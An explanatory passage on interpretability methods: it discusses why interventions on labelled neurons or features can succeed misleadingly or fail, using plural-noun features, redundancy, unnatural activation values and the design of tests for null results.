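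Solinsky and Pakhomov studied a first-layer feature that was active on plural nouns. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and swapped the feature's value between the two sentences. This strongly affected the choice of verb in both directions, but it was easier to make plural sentences singular than the reverse. Features for singular nouns were also less effective than those for plural nouns. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. If a neuron-based system worked this way, a "singular" neuron could fit its label well and still have little effect.

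A successful intervention can suggest the wrong label, as it did for another feature, number 961 in the fifth layer. Setting this feature to a high value at the end of prompts such as "The dogs that the woman sees" strongly promoted plural verbs, which would suggest the label "produce a plural verb". In normal operation, the feature depended on whether the noun inside the relative clause, here "woman", was singular or plural, rather than on the subject, "dogs". The model doesn't use it to make the next verb agree with a distant subject. Researchers therefore need to check that a neuron or feature normally takes the values they give it, in the contexts where the label applies.

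### Why changing a correctly labelled neuron can fail

A neuron can track a property without contributing to the network's use of that property. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that not all the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb. An intervention can also come too late. In a transformer, attention can copy the information that "dogs" is plural to a later word, where the model uses it to choose the verb. Changing the neuron at "dogs" in a layer after the copying would then have no effect on the verb, even if the neuron was essential in an earlier layer.

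Redundancy can hide the effect of a neuron that the network does use. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and the network chooses a plural verb whenever their sum is above 1.5:

| Intervention on a plural subject | Activations | Sum | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Plural |
| Set the first neuron to 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | Plural |
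| Set the first two neurons to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Singular |
| Set the first neuron to −1 | −1, 1, 1 | 1 | Singular |

The label "plural" is correct for all three neurons, and the network uses all three, but setting any one of them to its singular value changes nothing. The last row may also help explain why Antverg and Belinkov needed such large coefficients. An exaggerated change to a few neurons can outweigh those that keep their old values.

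A model can also get the same information from outside its neurons. DeSTA2.5-Audio receives a written transcript along with the recording. Lin and colleagues could steer its recognition of spoken languages for only one label in eight, perhaps because the transcript still revealed the original language.

However, the neuron never has the exaggerated value of −1 in normal use, so the later layers have not learned to respond to it. They may produce nonsense, as with "gran útil", or an effect that the neuron never normally has. Zero can be just as unnatural. If a hidden-state neuron averages 4 on singular nouns and 6 on plural ones, zero is far from both. If it averages −0.3 and 0.3, zero is halfway between them and may remove the information about number without favouring singular or plural. The network can then rely on other neurons and produce the same word as before.

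Some neurons may also affect the output only in combination with others. Suppose one neuron is active when an event is in the past, another is active when the next word should be a verb, and the network produces a past-tense verb only when both are active. Raising the first neuron's activation before a noun would do nothing, even though its label is correct. A test that changes one neuron at a time across mixed contexts would then average strong effects in some contexts with no effect in others. Changing a polysemantic neuron can clearly affect the labelled property but also cause many unwanted changes.

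### Interpreting a null result

If changing a neuron has no visible effect, the neuron wasn't necessary for that output, on those inputs, under that particular change. A small test can miss rare effects. If researchers change a neuron in 100 sentences and no output changes, the true rate of changed outputs could still be about 3%, because a test of 100 sentences would miss an effect that frequent about 5% of the time.

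The choice of test sentences matters even more. If Lakretz and colleagues had tested only beginnings such as "the boy", they would have seen no effect from changing either number unit. The effect appeared when another noun stood between the subject and the verb, because the network's simpler mechanism then gave the wrong answer. Researchers should therefore include sentences in which the network is likely to need the neuron.

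Researchers should also check that their method could have detected an effect. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, changing neurons chosen by their activity on the concept's words did change the output, so the failure of the neurons with matching GPT-4 descriptions is unlikely to be due only to a faulty method or an impossible task. Antverg and Belinkov got almost no effect from ablating 50 gender neurons but a large one from shifting the same neurons. If they had tried only ablation, they might have wrongly concluded that multilingual BERT didn't use those neurons.

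A null result for one neuron is also weak evidence about the whole network. To find out whether a model uses grammatical gender at all, researchers would need to change every neuron that carries it, or at least enough that a newly trained probe could no longer predict gender from the layer. If the model still produced the right genders, it would probably not be using that layer's information about gender. The label "gender" could still correctly describe when the individual neurons are active.
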